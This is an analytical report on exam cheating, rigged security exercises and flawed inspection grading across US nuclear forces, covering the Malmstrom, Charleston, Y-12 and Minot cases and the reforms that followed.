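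The Air Force said it found no cheating at its other two missile bases, but it had searched those bases much less thoroughly. Investigators interviewed leaders and held group discussions, and every crew member had to declare any knowledge of leaked tests. Nobody outside Malmstrom declared any. Wilson confirmed that investigators would have searched further only if a message on a phone had pointed to another base. Officers at Malmstrom started to admit what they knew after investigators already had messages, so the silence of crews who faced no such evidence does little to show that nobody cheated at the other bases.

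### Why the pass rate did not reveal the cheating

When James announced the case in January, she ordered the whole missile force to take a new test by the end of the next day. Of the first 100 officers to finish, about a fifth of the force, 97 passed. Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* quotes General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, as saying that this "matches our historical averages".

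This is decent evidence that most officers knew the material. They had little time to study, and even less to organise another exchange of answers while the force was under investigation. It also fits the claim that the officers who cheated had wanted perfect scores. But these were the first hundred people to finish. Even if they had been a random sample, 97 passes would be compatible with a true pass rate from about 91 to 99 percent. And a force-wide figure can't show how well the officers who had cheated at Malmstrom would have done on their own.

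Welsh offered the match with past results as reassurance, but it also explains why nobody had noticed the cheating. Suppose an officer would miss two of 30 questions on his own. He would pass with 93 percent, and if a friend texted him the answers, he would pass with 100 percent. If every officer at the base was like him, all of them could have cheated every month without changing the pass rate.

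The individual scores might have revealed the cheating. Commanders could have looked for a surge in perfect scores, a drop in the average when an examiner changed the questions without warning, or officers who had perfect test scores but were mediocre in the simulator. They had little reason to look, because they had demanded perfect scores.

The sharing also did damage that doesn't show up in a pass rate. If an officer reliably misses the same two questions, an instructor knows what to practise with him, but copied scores of 100 hide such gaps. Wilson acknowledged that fear of failure had kept people from identifying their weaknesses and working on them.

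### The Navy's reactor school at Charleston

The Navy trains reactor operators in Charleston, South Carolina, partly on ships moored there. Some experienced enlisted instructors at the school cheated on exams to qualify as engineering watch supervisors. Before 2007, somebody took a master file of the exams and answers off a Navy computer, and it circulated for at least seven years by private email, disk and thumb drive.

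Burns (2014), in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, reports that instructors cheated using a file of all 600 answers to five versions of the exam. Examiners used the versions in a predictable order, so an instructor with the file only needed a tip about which one came next. Written rules required frequent changes to the questions, but the questions had barely changed since 2004.

The exam system never caught anyone cheating. A sailor reported the cheating on 2 February 2014 because news reports about Malmstrom had made him more afraid of being caught. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, adds that seven others knew but kept quiet for fear of repercussions.

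The number of suspects grew in the Navy's case too, from about 30 among 150 watch-standers, according to *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014), to 78. The admiral in charge exonerated 32 of them and expelled 34 from the Navy. Two received light penalties, and ten remained under criminal investigation. He believed that the cheating had not spread beyond one training unit. His conclusion had more support than the Air Force's decision to clear its other bases, because investigators had interviewed more than 800 people, with help from the fleet's home ports.

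### The guards at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. Private contractors guard it for the Energy Department (DOE). The department's inspector general has twice found that guards saw a test in advance. The first of these tests was a field exercise.

Live exercises at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so planners simulated attacks on a computer and staged only a few with real people. In June 2003 they staged four. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but the guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had influenced them, but the inspector general concluded that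 nobody should rely on the results.

The site manager could see when the guards did too well because he had a separate forecast of how the test should go. Commanders at Malmstrom had no such forecast, so a launch officer who did too well just looked good at the job.

Several current and former guards told the inspector general that people had rigged exercises since the mid-1980s. By their account, managers had revealed which building and wall the mock attackers would target, parked trucks where defenders could use them as cover, and replaced weaker guards with better ones. Some guards had put the batteries in their laser-tag gear backwards, or smeared its sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that they could not be "killed". The inspector general found the guards credible but had no documents to support their accounts, and two employees they accused denied it. Even if only part of this is true,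 a field test can be rigged, just as a written one can, though the extra people and effort required give some protection.

The second case involved a written test. In July 2012 intruders reached the uranium storage building at Y-12, and the Energy Department sent inspectors to examine the whole security organisation. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, an inspector riding in a guard supervisor's patrol car noticed a copy, with answers, of the test that guards were to take the next day.

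The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test got there. Headquarters had emailed it, encrypted, to a few trusted people at the site and asked them to check it for accuracy. The federal security official who received it didn't think commenting was his job. The plant's main contractor passed it to a manager at the guard company, who passed it to two of his officers. One of them told a daily meeting that he had some revised "job knowledge questions" and sent them to the shift captains, and from there they spread down the ranks. In his email he warned the captains not to leave the questions lying around or let a guard have them in hand during an audit.

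The guards' supervisors all said they had taken the document for a training aid and overlooked the heading that marked it as a test. The inspector general did not believe they had overlooked the heading, but found no direct evidence that anyone meant to cheat. Headquarters had asked a contractor to review an exam of the contractor's own security. The inspector general had warned about a similar arrangement in 2004, when the guard company was helping to plan exercises for its own guards, and managers had agreed to act.

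### What the cases have in common

The independent team that reported to the Department of Defense in 2014 saw the same cause behind the cheating at Malmstrom and Charleston. In both places, exams meant to show whether somebody could do a task had come to decide that person's career. Sailors at Charleston needed the qualification to become chief petty officers. They had moved their families there, some had bought houses, and they studied after 12-hour workdays. The reviewers did not excuse the cheating, but they thought people respected an exam less when its importance to their careers had so little to do with its purpose.

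The questions had also got worse. Sailors complained to the reviewers about obscure questions and about having to memorise checklists that nobody should follow from memory at a reactor. They believed that examiners kept making the exam harder, and less relevant to the work, because outsiders would call it too easy if too many people passed. The reviewers found similar problems in the Air Force.

Y-12 only partly fits this explanation. The inspector general did not link either test to the careers of individual guards. The company had more obvious reasons to want a good result, since its fee depended partly on its performance and, in 2012, inspectors had come because of a serious failure. In all four cases, people who stood to gain from a good result could get hold of the test beforehand and pass it on with almost no effort or risk.

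### The reforms and how they have worked

The Air Force first changed the scoring. Almost immediately after the investigation, it began recording the monthly exams only as pass or fail, with the pass mark still at 90 percent. This was a sensible response to the cheating at Malmstrom because it removed the reason to turn a 93 into a 100. But it also eliminated the detailed scores that could have exposed a future leak, and it would have done little at Charleston, where people cheated to get the qualification itself.

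Wilson also announced that missile crews would move to the system the Air Force uses for its pilots. Over a 17-month cycle, an officer would take one open-book and one closed-book exam, complete a simulator session, and then have evaluators watch a real shift. Wilson was also considering quarterly tests drawn from a published list of questions. Publishing the questions would keep them from being leaked, though officers could still memorize the answers without understanding them. The new cycle would resemble the mix of assessments that reactor operators face.

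By early 2015, according to Lowther, the Air Force had replaced the monthly written exams with an extra simulator session in which a mistake no longer got anyone removed from duty. This restored some of the practice time crews had lost. Squadrons also got their instructors back from the support unit, and officers were to spend three years on crew and then three as instructors or evaluators, so that the people judging crews would know the work better.

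The independent reviewers wanted to go further and let qualified crews record their own training during real shifts, as pilots do. They argued that crews took constant supervision as a sign that nobody trusted them. That may be true, but in 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some Oak Ridge guards had signed for refresher training they never received. If crews keep their own records, somebody should compare a sample of those records with the training that took place.

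The Navy tightened access to its exams. The Energy Department's inspectors began sending emails that recipients could not forward, and at least once they reviewed a test in person with site representatives. These steps make tests harder to leak, but they don't address the reasons people cheat.

The evidence that the Air Force's reforms worked is thin. Lowther returned to all three missile bases a year after the investigation, spoke to more than 50 people and found what he called a "stark contrast" with his first visit. But he was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write the recommendations, and he mostly described what the Air Force had changed and how people felt about it. Some of the more experienced officers he met worried that a new commander would move the money and staff elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War. To find out whether crews had become more proficient or more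 honest, the Air Force would have had to compare their simulator performance before and after the reforms and occasionally give them an unfamiliar test without warning.

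## Inspecting the unit

At Malmstrom and Charleston, the organisations being tested ran their own exams. A surety inspection instead brings in a team from outside the unit for several days. *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (Aftergood, 2017) quotes an Air Force definition of the inspection that covers every stage of handling a weapon, from receiving and storing it to loading it, locking it and making it safe.

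### How a surety inspection works

The chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff sets inspection policy for all the services in an instruction that is unclassified but not released by the Pentagon. *Department of the Navy Nuclear Weapons Technical Inspections* (2010) gives the fullest public description of the steps. In the Navy, a fleet commander orders the inspection, appoints a chief inspector and decides afterwards whether the unit may go on handling nuclear weapons. In the Air Force, the major command that owns the wing sends the team. Inspectors therefore come from outside the unit, but they work for a commander who needs that unit to be ready.

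The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, reported in *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) that the Air Force and the Navy inspected on quite different scales. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also carried out its own inspections.

| | Air Force | Navy | Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A whole wing | Usually one submarine crew | Units of both services |
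| Interval | 18 months | 15 months, give or take three | 60 months in 2008, 54 by 2014 |
| Length | 6 to 8 days | 3 to 4 days | Alongside the service's inspection |
| Inspectors | 65 to 80 | 12 to 15 | Join the service's team |

The Navy also held "no notice" inspections, but a unit could get up to three working days' warning. That was too little time to train a weak crew, but enough to tidy the files and put the best people on the roster. Units also knew the interval between inspections, so they could estimate when the next one would come.

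Navy inspectors covered up to 15 areas. They compared stock records, shipping documents and custody receipts with a physical count of weapons and components. They had the unit prepare, but not send, a mock report on the status of its weapons, and checked it for errors. They also reviewed staffing, safety training, radiation records and the Personnel Reliability Program. For the practical part, technicians carried out procedures on training weapons, treating them as real, and the unit responded to a simulated nuclear weapon incident.

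At the missile wings, the Air Force used a readiness inspection every 36 months, rather than the surety inspection, to test whether a wing could carry out its wartime task. Bomber wings had no nuclear readiness inspections between 1992 and 1996, and when these resumed, they were half as frequent. Inspectors tried to fill the gap by adding exercises, such as loading a bomber, to the surety inspection, but they left out the time limits. The Defense Science Board pointed out that a crew that did well without a deadline had not shown that it could do the same work in a crisis.

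The chief inspector rated each area and then the unit as a whole. One critical deficiency made the whole unit unsatisfactory. Several lesser deficiencies could have the same effect if the chief inspector judged that together they made the weapons unsafe, insecure or unreliable. In 2008, the command in charge of the bombers warned that a wing could fail its inspection because a transport vehicle had the wrong tyre pressure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Tyre pressure matters more if the vehicle carries nuclear weapons, but because a fault like this could fail a wing, an outsider can learn very little from an "unsatisfactory" rating alone about how bad the problems were.

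If a U.S. Navy crew made a serious mistake, inspectors could let it repeat the task on the spot and recertify the unit the same day. The Navy still counted the result as unsatisfactory in its statistics. This was a good rule, because otherwise retakes could have raised the pass rate.

A unit that lost its certification could not handle real weapons, and qualified outsiders had to supervise the work or do it themselves. The fleet commander could withhold recertification until the unit fixed specific faults. Within ten working days of receiving the final report, the unit had to state what it had done about each deficiency.

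A unit that failed an inspection did not always lose its certification. The missile wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming failed in December 2008, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it remained certified for its mission. The Air Force had to retest it within 90 days, and only in the areas where it had fallen short. About a dozen inspectors retested the wing over three days the following March, and the magazine reported that it passed.

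### What inspectors missed before 2007

In August 2007, a B-52 bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Defense Science Board traced part of the problem to a shortcut that had become normal over the years. People who moved a weapon around the base no longer formally recorded each change of custody. They assumed that custody stayed the same unless the weapon was due to leave the base, so a single missed check could send a weapon to the wrong place.

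Surety inspectors regularly examined the stages where things went wrong: taking weapons out of storage, driving them to the aircraft, loading them and handing them over to the aircrew. The board found no inspection report that identified the shortcut. It also found that the Air Force had no formal training for its inspectors and no formal qualifications for joining a team. The only available course, run by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, held its first class in April 2008.

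The inspection results after the incident are even harder to explain. Between September 2007 and April 2008, when inspectors should have been most alert, they carried out 21 surety inspections and passed 20 units. Yet weeks after the incident, the board's members were still seeing confusion and questionable practices in bomber units.

### A second team of inspectors

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency checked the services' inspectors in two ways. Sometimes its staff inspected a unit at the same time as the service's team and wrote their own report. At other times they watched the service's team at work and assessed the team instead of the unit.

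The second layer detected the leniency but had no power to correct the ratings. When the agency's staff inspected alongside the Air Force in those months, they considered five of the units unsatisfactory, but only one officially failed. The Air Force's report alone decided the rating, which stood even if the two teams later settled their disagreement. Senior Pentagon leaders didn't review the agency's reports either.

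The Defense Science Board wanted the agency to stop most of its parallel inspections and watch the service's team at every inspection instead. Years of parallel inspections had not made the Air Force's teams much better. They also produced few useful trends, because there were only three bomber wings and three missile wings, with a visit every five years.

This would have focused the agency's effort on the weakness. But the strongest evidence of leniency, five failures against one, came from having two teams judge the same units. If the agency's staff only watched, they would need to write down their own grade before seeing the official one. In the Navy, the service's inspectors and the agency's agreed beforehand who would inspect what, and then issued one report. This avoided arguments, but it meant there were no separate judgments to compare.

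The independent team that reported to the Department of Defense in 2014 also wanted to end parallel inspections, which almost everyone in the force found confusing. It proposed moving oversight of the inspectors to Strategic Command and European Command. Because these commands would have to fight with the weapons, they have good reason to want honest results, though they would also lose forces whenever a unit failed.

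### The burden by 2013

In 2008, the Air Force made its inspections stricter. The bomber wing at Minot failed that May, and by the end of the year the missile wing at F.E. Warren had become at least the third unit to fail. Because the standards had changed, these failures don't show that units were getting worse. But given what the board had seen in bomber units, some of them probably reflected real problems.

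The number of inspections also grew. According to the 2014 reviewers, the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar events in 2013. These covered more than 100 days and took up 293 days of leaders' time, counting squadron commanders and above. The wing also had 59 other visits, including one by a French delegation. The unit that maintains submarine missiles at Bangor, in Washington state, recorded 100 inspections by outside agencies in a year, and had just been through five straight weeks of them when the reviewers arrived.

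Inspection teams had also grown. By 2014, a surety inspection of an Air Force wing could involve 90 people from three organisations in the United States, and 150 people in Europe. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) describes 60 inspectors visiting a remote unit of 135. In the unit's cramped maintenance trailer, inspectors outnumbered the people doing the work three to one. Some of the visitors were there to learn, because the Air Force trained new inspectors during real inspections.

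Some of these figures are less dramatic than they look. The 32 events at Minot include the wing's own exercises to prepare for outside inspectors, and a good unit would run some of those anyway. The 293 days were spread across all the wing's leaders. If there were 20 of them, each working 250 days a year, inspections took about 6 percent of their time. But the 293 days leave out everyone below squadron commander, who did most of the preparation. The count at Bangor doesn't show how long each inspection lasted.

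### "Inspection is the mission"

The reviewers' main complaint was that inspections had led commanders to treat passing them as the job itself, even between visits.

An entire wing could fail its inspection because of one tired airman and one strict inspector, with serious consequences for the wing's commander. Some inspectors judged people by what they thought the writer of a procedure had meant, so an airman could follow the text and still be faulted. Commanders protected themselves by adding checks, paperwork and supervision. One senior sergeant told the reviewers that his people spent "more time proving we are doing our job right than actually doing our job." The extra supervision meant that experienced sergeants and officers spent their days overseeing routine work that more junior people should have supervised.

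This left less time for training, and the reviewers thought people became less skilled as a result. If the unit then made a mistake, it got more inspections and lost more time. Meanwhile, its records could look better than ever because people had put so much effort into them. That effort could go into details such as the size of stickers. The Defense Science Board found that inspectors at one base had recorded a major finding because red stickers on personnel files measured 1.5 inches instead of 2.

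Most commanders admitted that they kept up the reliability programme's extra record checks to avoid findings. The evidence that the extra inspections reduced people's skill was much weaker, because the reviewers did not measure anybody's skill before and after them. The reviewers also found other reasons for poor training. New maintenance technicians at missile and bomber bases could wait 12 to 20 months to start training because the bases lacked classrooms, working equipment and experienced people. Fewer inspections would have freed some of the experienced people, but would not have fixed the equipment.

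### Whether tough inspection was the problem

One objection to lenient inspection is that the Air Force had tried it, and six warheads were flown across the country by mistake. In 2008, a Defense Science Board task force recommended holding readiness inspections twice as often and writing rules covering how to do each task as well as what to achieve. The same task force, under the same chairman, later reviewed the results twice.

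The board's 2010 assessment found that the measures taken after 2007 had restored high standards of professionalism and discipline, but that some of them had become counterproductive. When its members returned between August and December 2012, they again found a disciplined force that performed its mission well. That finding deserves some caution, because by then officers at Malmstrom had been sharing test answers for about a year. Still, the board had complained in 2008 that inspectors were too soft, so its later complaints about excessive inspection can't be dismissed as hostility to inspection itself.

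By 2012, the Air Force was already trying to reduce the load. The command in charge of missiles and bombers had appointed a "gatekeeper" to limit visits to its wings. It was also moving towards having wings inspect themselves, with outside inspectors confirming or disputing their reports. The board believed the reduction was real, but noticed that units filled the freed time with small exercises to prepare for larger ones, which prepared them for the next outside inspection. That helps to explain why Minot still had 32 events the following year.

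On balance, the reviewers were right that the volume of inspections had become harmful, but the events of 2007 and 2008 are a warning against softer grading. The poorly trained inspectors had already looked at the right activities and accepted what they saw, so more visits from them would probably not have uncovered the custody shortcut. A smaller team that knew the work and failed a unit only for faults that endangered a weapon would have addressed both complaints. The Navy's inspections of submarine crews were fairly close to this in 2008. Inspectors had to cite a written rule for every finding, and sailors of all ranks told the board that the inspections were effective.

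### What changed after 2014

The inspection intervals and notice periods of 2008 to 2014 may no longer apply, because many of the rules have changed. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Nuclear Weapons Technical Inspections* (2015) replaced the 2010 version and is now inactive. The U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force Inspection System* (2015) replaced the August 2013 rules that were in force at the time of the 2014 review. The Air Force's current rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *The Inspection System of the Department of the Air Force* (2023), amended in July 2025.

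Inspectors now rely less on records when they check the reliability programme. The U.S. Air Force still sets a minimum share of records for staff to review on assistance visits, which are meant to help a unit before its inspection.

Outsiders have lost access to the results. In 2017, the Air Force began to classify whether units passed or failed nuclear inspections, and stopped units from mentioning the results even in award citations. It said that it wanted to avoid revealing weaknesses to adversaries. Keeping failures secret does require keeping passes secret too, since people could otherwise infer that a unit had failed when no result was published. But Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Aftergood that the military had published results for decades without any reported harm, and that the change would conveniently hide embarrassing failures.

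The Pentagon's cost assessment office divided the 2014 recommendations into 247 items and tracked them. GAO reported that senior officials had closed 77 of the items by April 2017. The office recorded whether someone had taken the promised action. It also chose measures of whether the original problem had gone away, and consulted them before an item was closed. Its officials expected that carrying out most of the recommendations and measuring their effects would take about 15 years.

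GAO mainly criticized the Pentagon for not consistently recording what could go wrong with its remedies. The tracking system had a space for risks, but officials had filled it in for only 63 of the 247 items. Officials knew, for example, that extra pay for some nuclear personnel might damage the morale of those who didn't qualify, but they did not enter this in the system before closing the item. In December 2016, the Pentagon handed most of the tracking to the services, although the cost assessment office still had to review each item before closure. When GAO reported, the services had not formally added any key risks.

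A separate internal review in 2014 found that units' self-assessments already described many of the force's problems, but that many senior leaders did not know what was in them. Relying more on self-inspection would save units some time, but it would make the force safer only if someone with the power to act read the results.

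## When inspection grades and official statements part from internal findings

On 18 March 2013, the public affairs office at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota announced that the 91st Missile Wing, which operates 150 Minuteman III missiles, had received an overall rating of "Satisfactory" in a major inspection (Minot Air Force Base, *Consolidated Unit Inspection a success*, 2013). On 12 April, an officer who helped run the wing's launch crews told them by email that they were in a crisis. Reporters later obtained both the email and the crews' inspection results, so outsiders can compare the two accounts in unusual detail.

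### What the public heard about Minot

Inspectors from Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's missiles and nuclear bombers, visited in the first half of March. They rated the wing outstanding, excellent, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory in each of 22 areas. The Air Force's written count, in Salanitri's *SecAF, CSAF share confidence in nuclear enterprise*, was one outstanding, 14 excellent, six satisfactory and one marginal. General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress the count was 14 excellent, seven satisfactory and one marginal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cold Comfort* (2013). The Air Force repeated its written count a month later in Blais's *Missile officer recertification program makes great strides* (2013), so Welsh had probably counted the outstanding area as satisfactory.

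Both counts include one marginal area, missile crew operations, the work of the officers who would launch the missiles. Colonel Robert Vercher, the wing commander, compared the marginal rating to a D at school, poor but still a pass. Welsh told Congress that missile wings rarely do so badly in that area. The March announcement gave only the overall rating, so readers could not tell from it that the launch officers had the worst result in the wing.

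### What commanders told the crews

Lieutenant Colonel Jay Folds, deputy commander of the group that staffs the wing's 15 launch control centres, wrote the April email. Burns's *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* reported its contents after the Associated Press obtained a copy. Folds told his crews that the inspection amounted to a failure, and that commanders had since found "such rot in the crew force" that people on alert tolerated broken safety rules and possible compromises of launch codes to save themselves trouble. He also blamed officers who followed the rules themselves but didn't challenge those who broke them, according to ABC News' *17 Air Force Officers Have Nuke Launch Keys Revoked*.

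Commanders took 17 launch officers off duty for retraining, though the Air Force later gave the number as 19. The wing had about 150 launch officers, so roughly one in eight lost the authority to launch. A spokeswoman told Burns that the Air Force had never sidelined so many at once. Other crews worked extra hours, and the Air Force borrowed officers from elsewhere to fill the gaps.

An internal email is not necessarily more accurate than a press release, and Folds wrote his to shock his crews. Vercher called him a passionate leader who was embarrassed by the result. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley told Congress that everyone regretted the word "rot", and that Folds had meant the attitude of a few crew members who "can do the job". But the Air Force itself wrote of "proficiency shortfalls" as well as complacency. Removing an eighth of the launch officers was also a drastic response to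 a few bad attitudes, which suggests that the commanders believed much of what Folds had written.

### How failing crews received a passing grade

Speaking Truth to Power, a Philadelphia group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, asked the military for its records of the inspection in May 2013. It sued after receiving no documents, Courthouse News reported. West Hawaii Today's *Air Force nuclear crew failings worse than reported*, an Associated Press report from March 2014, is based on the Air Force documents that the group eventually obtained. The documents show that the people responsible for missile operations would have failed their part of the inspection if their marks had been counted alone. One briefing slide read, "Missileer technical proficiency substandard." The inspectors had blended the operators' marks with the better marks of support staff, such as cooks and facility managers,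 and the base's highly rated training programme raised the result further.

Inspectors had tested 11 crews in the launch simulator. They rated three of the 11, or 27 percent, as unqualified, which the Air Force defines as an unacceptable level of safety, performance or knowledge. Five crews got the top rating and three got the one below it. Because the sample is small, if inspectors had picked the crews at random, the result would be compatible with an unqualified rate of about 6 to 61 percent among all the wing's crews.

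The three two-person crews that failed in the simulator account for at most six of the 19 sidelined officers. Commanders identified the others by reviewing training, routine tests and simulator sessions. The inspectors' sample therefore missed most of the officers whom commanders thought unfit for duty.

Suppose, as a made-up example of blending, that missile operations has a pass mark of 70 out of 100 and that inspectors give the launch crews half the weight.

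| Illustrative example | Weight | Score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crews | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Support staff | 30% | 85 | 25.5 |
| Training programme | 20% | 95 | 19 |
| Missile operations as a whole | 100% | | 74.5 |

The crews' score is ten points below the pass mark, yet missile operations as a whole passes comfortably. With the other scores unchanged, the crews' score could have dropped to 51 before the whole area failed.

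Averaging a second time hides even more. Suppose the wing's overall score is the plain average of 22 areas, and every area except missile operations scores 88. The wing then scores 87.4. If the crews had scored zero, missile operations would have failed with 44.5, but the wing would still have scored 86, so someone who saw only the wing's score could hardly tell a mediocre launch force from a useless one.

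Averaging inspection grades makes sense when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A good training programme can partly make up for weak crews, since it should produce better ones next year. But a good cook can't make up for a crew that mishandles a launch order. For groups like launch crews, inspectors need a rule that fails the whole unit if the group fails.

### Test scores before and after the inspection

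The same documents cast doubt on the wing's monthly written exams. In the two years before the inspection, 87 percent of the tests had perfect scores. In the three months after it, 46 percent did, and in May only 20 percent did. Crews' errors on essential tasks in the written tests rose from about 16 a month in the ten months of tests before the inspection (162 in total) to 107 a month in the three months after it (321 in total).

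Air Force investigators found that Minot's commanders had not ensured that anyone supervised these tests. They also reported that crews saw "group testing" as a way to look after one another and felt pressure to score 100 percent. Crews had probably been helping each other with the answers, although harder questions or stricter marking after the inspection might account for part of the change. This evidence makes it harder to accept the Air Force's statement, later in March 2014, that it had found no cheating outside Malmstrom.

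An earlier warning came in 2010, when evaluators tested 13 Minot crews in the simulator and found two unqualified. The following year they found only one unqualified crew among 32 at the other two missile bases. The difference was a reason to look more closely, though it is weak evidence by itself. If the three unqualified crews had been distributed at random among the 45, at least two would have been at Minot about one time in five. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command, told a House panel in May 2013 that he had reviewed the wing's inspections for the past three or four years and that all had been satisfactory.

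The crews then improved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Work* reported that 17 of the 19 officers had regained their certification by the summer. Of the other two, one still faced disciplinary action and one had moved to a job that did not require certification. When evaluators tested 12 crews in September, 11 got the top rating and the other was unqualified. In March, only five of 11 crews had got the top rating. Luck alone would produce so large a jump only about one time in 40.

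### Failure and a perfect score at Malmstrom

Inspectors failed the wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in August 2013, then gave it a perfect result in October. Its launch officers were sharing exam answers throughout this period.

The August visit was a surety inspection. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection*, the wing failed because of "tactical-level errors" in one of several exercises, and these had nothing to do with the command and control of nuclear weapons. In Malmstrom Air Force Base's *341st Missile Wing commander issues statement on NSI results* (2013), the wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, said inspectors had rated ten of 13 areas outstanding or excellent and one satisfactory. He said a single deficiency had made two related areas unacceptable, which was enough to fail the wing, and he compared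 this to getting no credit for a physics problem because the final answer is slightly off.

Malmstrom's inspectors applied the kind of rule that would have exposed the launch crews' weaknesses at Minot. If they had simply averaged the grades, a wing rated outstanding or excellent in 10 of 13 areas would probably have passed.

Neither statement revealed what the errors were. The Associated Press found out in May 2014 from an internal review it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014) has the full account. In the exercise, attackers captured a missile silo, and the wing's security forces could not retake it quickly enough. The Air Force reviewers called this a "critical deficiency". They mainly blamed insufficient training, along with the wing's "leadership culture" and a lack of standard simulations across the missile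 force.

Senior officers had described the failure differently in August. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who led Global Strike Command, spoke of "relatively low-ranking" airmen, according to Time's *Air Force Nuclear Unit Fails Key Security Test* (2013). Stanley spoke of "very young Airmen". Donley had similarly reminded senators in May that the launch officers at Minot were mostly lieutenants. Senator Dick Durbin called this "cold comfort", since these lieutenants held the launch keys. In both cases the Air Force's internal investigators placed some of the blame higher up, and at Minot they concluded that senior leaders had failed to build a culture of accountability.

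Stanley later told the Associated Press that inspectors had staged the attack in a way his airmen had never seen, and that the airmen had missed the time limit by seconds. If he was right, the failure was narrower than it sounds. But a surprising exercise is a better test than a familiar one, because real attackers are unlikely to choose a method the guards have practised.

Nine days after the inspection, Stanley fired the officer in charge of his security forces. Inspectors returned on 21–24 October and found no errors or deficiencies. In Air Force Global Strike Command's *Malmstrom earns highest possible grade on Limited Nuclear Surety Inspection*, Stanley said the wing had wanted to prove "we truly are the best at what we do".

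### Why the accounts diverged

At Minot, averaging accounts for much of the gap between the public grade and what commanders thought of their crews. At Malmstrom, the perfect score misled people because the inspection was so narrow. The October team retested the security portion of the failed inspection, and may well have judged that correctly. The retest did not cover whether launch officers took their exams honestly, or an incident that May, described in CBS News' *AP: Nuclear missile base security failed takeover drill*, in which a Malmstrom crew left its capsule's blast door open while one officer slept, and then lied to the squadron commander about it. Stanley was wrong to present a clean result in one area as proof of the whole wing's quality.

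Preparation also helped. The wing knew that inspectors would return within 90 days and what they would test, and it had about ten weeks to practise. A failed unit ought to practise, but the October result shows what the guards could do after weeks of concentrated training. It is much weaker evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary night the following year.

Surprise visits remove some of this advantage, but inspectors still see only the people on duty and the activities they have come to check. In May 2013, Global Strike Command inspected all its missile units without notice, and Welsh told reporters that everything "went very well", according to Government Executive's *Air Force Begins Reinstating Suspended Personnel at Nuclear Launch Site* (2013). Most of the 19 officers at Minot were still in retraining, so the inspectors saw a wing without many of its weakest crew members. The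 visit to Malmstrom didn't uncover the answer-sharing, which was already under way.

Officials also responded to questions about the missile crews by vouching for the weapons. When senators raised the problems with the launch officers, Welsh said he didn't believe there was a "nuclear surety risk" at Minot, and Donley called the missile force safe, secure and reliable. After Malmstrom failed, Kowalski said the safety of the arsenal was not in question. These answers were relevant, since the public may care most about the weapons, but a missile can sit safely in its silo, behind locks and coded switches, while the officers who control it don't know their job. Someone asking whether the operators are competent needs to know how they performed.

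Secrecy made all of this harder to notice. The phrase "tactical-level errors" was accurate but left out the fact that guards had failed to retake a nuclear missile. The Air Force said at the time that details could expose vulnerabilities, and before releasing the review it removed the section on what the guards did wrong. It had a good reason to hide the tactics, but the reviewers' criticism of training and leadership was much less useful to an attacker, and the public had to wait nine months for it.

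### The Air Force's defence

Kehler defended the inspections in *Stratcom Chief* (Miles, 2013), saying he would worry if every unit passed, because that would suggest that inspectors were not being tough enough. Kowalski made a similar argument about Malmstrom, saying the inspections were "designed to be tough to pass".

History supports Kehler on this point. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Air Force's nuclear units passed all 18 of their surety inspections in 2006 and 2007. In those two years, one unit sent missile parts to Taiwan by mistake and another let six nuclear warheads leave on a bomber. The Air Force then made the inspections stricter, and in 2008 units failed five out of 22, which lowered the pass rate from 100 to 77 percent. The earlier figure was almost certainly more misleading. A task force under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the pattern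 of pass rates over ten years pointed to a fault in the inspections themselves. Government Executive's *Air Force to strengthen inspections and expand training for nuclear mission* (2008) reports that the task force also found no common procedure across the commands that carried out the inspections.

The defence can excuse any result. The Air Force treated Minot's pass in March as a success for the wing, and Malmstrom's failure in August as a sign of tough inspectors. If good results always reflect well on the unit and bad ones always reflect well on the inspectors, the public can't learn anything from either.

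An outsider checking the claim about a demanding standard would need to know which fault caused each failure and whether inspectors had changed the standard since the last visit. A second team's independent grade for the same exercise would also help. A spokeswoman blamed the two missile-wing failures in late 2008 on "administrative and paperwork issues". If she was right, and if the same paperwork would have passed two years earlier, those failures fit the claim well. Malmstrom's failure fits it badly, because the internal reviewers found that the guards were short of training.

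The claim that weapons were never at risk requires different evidence. Someone outside the command would have to read the log of safety violations at Minot and the investigation of the possible code compromises that Folds mentioned. Officials told Burns that one officer had deliberately broken a rule in a way that could have compromised launch codes, but that missile safety and security had not been compromised. That may be true, since the missile force has several safeguards against misuse by one crew. To confirm it, a reviewer would need to know which safeguard had prevented harm and whether it would have worked if the officer had intended harm.

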